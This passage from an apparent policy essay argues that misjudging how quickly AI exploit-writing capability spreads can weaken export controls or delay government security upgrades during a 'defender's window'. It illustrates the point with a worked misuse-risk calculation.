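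The belief that capabilities spread almost immediately can also weaken safeguards. In June 2026 Uren called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thought governments should put less effort into export bans and strict safeguards. In July, open-weight models were still well behind at writing exploits. A government that had abandoned restrictions in June would have given up some months in which defenders had better tools than most attackers.

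### Leaving defences unprepared because of an underrated rival

Uren advised improving the security of government and private systems to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a similar warning, describing the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. Anyone who overestimates how long this period will last may start improving security too late.

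The earlier misuse calculation can show how much such a delay raises the risk. Suppose a government needs 12 months to strengthen its systems, which will cut the monthly rate of serious misuse from 0.05 to 0.01. It expects attackers to have the capability in 18 months, so it waits 6 months before starting. But the attackers have it in 7 months, so the systems are exposed for 11 months, and the chance of serious misuse within two years is about 46 per cent. If the government had started at once, the systems would have been exposed for 5 months, and the chance would have been about 31 per cent.

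If attackers really had needed 18 months, both plans would have left the same risk of about 6 per cent. Starting immediately would only have meant paying for the work six months sooner.
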